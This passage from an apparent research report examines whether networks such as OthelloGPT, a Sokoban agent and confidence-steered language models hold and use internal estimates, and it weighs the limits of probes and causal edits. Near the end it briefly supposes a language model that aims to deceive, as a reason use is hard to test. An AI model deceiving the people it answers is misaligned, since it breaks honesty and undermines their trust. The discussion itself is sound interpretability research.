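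According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found that OthelloGPT first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) questions how coherent such a record is. If two openings lead to the same board, a model that tracks the board should allow the same moves after both. A model trained on championship games failed to do this for most pairs. It also failed immediately when the researchers diverted games onto unexpected legal moves, whereas a model trained on random games played almost perfectly.

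Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the original claim. They trained seven language models on Othello and report that the models learned similar board features, which could be matched to the real board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work had provided. But it concerns what the models encode, so it doesn't address the finding that one model treated identical boards differently.

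The two sides are easier to reconcile if coherence depends on training. In the original study, the championship model already did worse, with 5 per cent of its moves illegal and a probe error of at least 9 per cent. Evidence of incoherence doesn't refute the editing experiments, because a model can use a faulty or incomplete record of the board. But the evidence does limit what those experiments support, because an edit that works on typical positions may not work on unusual ones.

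The Othello board is also not a world model as this report uses the term. Richens and colleagues distinguish a model that predicts what will happen next from a representation of the current state, and they give the Othello work as an example of a state representation.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

A second case comes closer to an agent that looks ahead. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of it.

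They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the network's activity for that square, but did far better than a probe given the square's raw contents. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans decoded by the probes predicted its later actions steadily better as the wait went on.

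They then edited the plans in levels they had built with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short route. They added activity that stood for "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an edit that simply stopped the agent from working would have counted as a failure.

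Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits. Success rates for random edits varied greatly with the direction drawn, so a single random control could have been very misleading.

This is strong evidence that the agent uses its plans. It took a worse route because of the edit but still got all the boxes onto their targets, which suggests that it used the plans to pursue its goal. The experiment also shows that "model-free" can describe how someone built an agent without describing how the agent chooses. But Sokoban involves no chance, and the probes read the agent's plans for its own moves and the boxes, so the experiment doesn't show an agent acting on an estimated probability.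 Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a few other cases but leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan like this.

### Confidence in language models

The closest recent work to the button test concerns a language model's confidence in its own answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

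In GPT-4o, confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. This was a correlation, so the researchers then edited the activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They calculated the difference between its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on questions where that preference was weak, then added or subtracted this difference.

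Without any edit, the model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. The strongest edit towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest edit towards high confidence cut it to 7.0 per cent. Intermediate edits had intermediate effects. The researchers estimate that about 67 per cent of the total effect came through shifting confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 per cent through changing how the model turned confidence into a choice.

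These edits clearly changed the model's choice, but they may not have changed an estimate. The researchers picked the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The difference they added could therefore carry a general tendency to answer, much like an edit that makes the robot more likely to raise its right arm. The 67 per cent figure doesn't settle this. The model always gave its most probable option, and abstaining was one of the options, so a shift of probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain.

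Kumaran and colleagues chose their method because they wanted to edit the confidence signals that the model was using when it could abstain. But building the edit from the first round, where the model could not abstain, would give better evidence that confidence was responsible. A linear probe explained 58 per cent of the variation in confidence in that round, so there was a confidence signal from which to build the edit.

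They also ran an experiment that could supply a proper switching point. They told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100 per cent. In Gemma, one extra point of confidence ordinarily offset about 0.66 points of threshold. If an edit raised Gemma's confidence by 20 points, the threshold at which it switched to abstaining should rise by about 13 points. They did not test this prediction, because they edited confidence and varied the threshold in separate experiments.

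Other studies edit a model's internal activity to examine the confidence it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports evidence that a model stores its confidence soon after answering and retrieves it when someone asks for a rating. The request comes later in the text, so the model cannot be preparing a reply to it when it stores the confidence. Edits at two control positions had no effect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar edits to test for a causal link between internal activity and stated confidence in three smaller models. Such a link would show that a model uses this activity to report a number, but a separate test would be needed to show that it uses the activity to make decisions.

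### How edits can mislead

An edit can put a network into a state that it would never enter on its own. The robot's activity may contain both its estimate and traces of the presses that the estimate came from. If the observer sets the estimate to 0.3 while the traces still reflect one start in ten presses, the conflict between them may affect the robot's next bet. Keeping edits small reduces this problem. The observer could also copy in activity recorded when the robot faced a button with a chance of 0.3, but this might also copy other information about that button, such as its position on the panel.

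Backup pathways can instead hide use. When Li and colleagues changed a square in the Othello network, later layers partly undid the change using unedited information, so they had to repeat the edit at every following layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* also found hints that the network can predict legal moves in more than one way near the end of a game. If the robot averaged two copies of its estimate and the observer changed only one from 0.1 to 0.3, the switch would move to 10 instead of 15. If the second copy took over only when the first was missing, removing the first would change nothing, even though the robot normally used it. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence against use than a successful edit is for it.

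The most general problem is that researchers can find almost anything in a network if they interpret it flexibly enough. They often test whether a network follows an algorithm by running it on one input and replacing part of its activity with activity from another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count that as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The test needs a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and researchers usually require that map to be linear.

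Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task without such a restriction. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal activity, and that some activity in each layer can produce each possible output. A map with complete information about the network can then select activity that produces the output the algorithm requires.

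They also tried this in practice. In one task, a model reads a sentence such as one in which Kristi gives something to Juana, and has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, the swaps gave the predicted result every time, even in untrained networks with random parameters. These maps also worked for two small trained models that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the results matched the predictions almost perfectly only in a fully trained model.

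The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. For the button, the observer can reduce the risk of overfitting by choosing a simple probe, fixing it before making any edits, and testing it on new buttons and new goals. A simple probe may still miss an estimate that the network stores in a complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated the map should be.

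### Whether the test is circular

Richens and colleagues object for a different reason to using edits as proof that a network has a world model. Researchers typically require the agent's behaviour to change consistently after an edit, as if the world itself had changed. In a footnote, Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent's regret stays within a limit under such changes. By Richens and Everitt's theorem about announced changes, such an agent must have a causal world model. Assuming consistent behaviour therefore already assumes the world model, and the argument risks being circular.

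The charge is fair if a researcher takes consistency for granted, or keeps trying different probes and edits until the behaviour looks right. It is much weaker if consistency is a prediction that can fail. BERT predicted words no less well without the starts of phrases, though it could have done worse. The robot's switch could stay at 5 after the edit to 0.3, since the procedure does not require it to move.

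The charge is even weaker when the question is whether an agent uses an estimate, because an edit measures use directly, without assuming that the agent will do well afterwards. The observer still needs separate evidence that the state carries the estimate, which the probe and its controls are meant to provide.

An observer who requires consistency can also miss cases of use. A robot that switches at 0.5/p consults its estimate every time, but it would fail the requirement because its bets move in the wrong direction. Consistent behaviour is therefore a good test for goal-serving use but too strict a test for use in general.

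### Four conditions for belief

Even an estimate that passes these tests may not be a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for an internal representation in a language model to count as belief-like. An estimate can meet each condition more or less fully.

They argue that researchers should look inside language models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. A model can't receive winnings, for example, and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder later found that the strongest models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well. This weakens the argument, but it doesn't show what happens inside the models.

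The first condition is accuracy. A probe's readings should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because such beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But accuracy can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes were detecting a feature that merely happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

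The second condition is coherence. Degrees of belief should roughly obey the rules of probability, so a robot that gives the pump a 0.1 chance of starting should give it a 0.9 chance of not starting. Rewording a statement should not change the degree of belief, and the same method should work for combinations of statements. Coherence isn't enough either, because many things other than the model's beliefs are coherent, such as what most people in the West believe.

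Uniformity, the third condition, requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a method that works only on subjects where we already know the model's beliefs would be of little help elsewhere. They cite some weak evidence that current models fail this condition. The direction in a model's activity that marks truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

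The fourth condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation in a way appropriate for a belief, so that its performance generally improves when its beliefs become truer. The counter on the machine with the printed list could meet the first three conditions for any die, but it fails this one.

Herrmann and Levinstein's condition is closer to goal-serving use than to use alone. In the dice game, the machine that switches at 1/p dollars uses its estimate. But it would do better with a false estimate of 0.18 than with the correct one, because it would then switch at $5.56, the best possible point. Its estimate therefore does not function as a belief.

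They acknowledge that use is hard to test in language models because an observer often doesn't know what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but changing the same belief would alter their answers in different ways. The observer of the worn button can predict which way the switch should move only by knowing the robot's goal.
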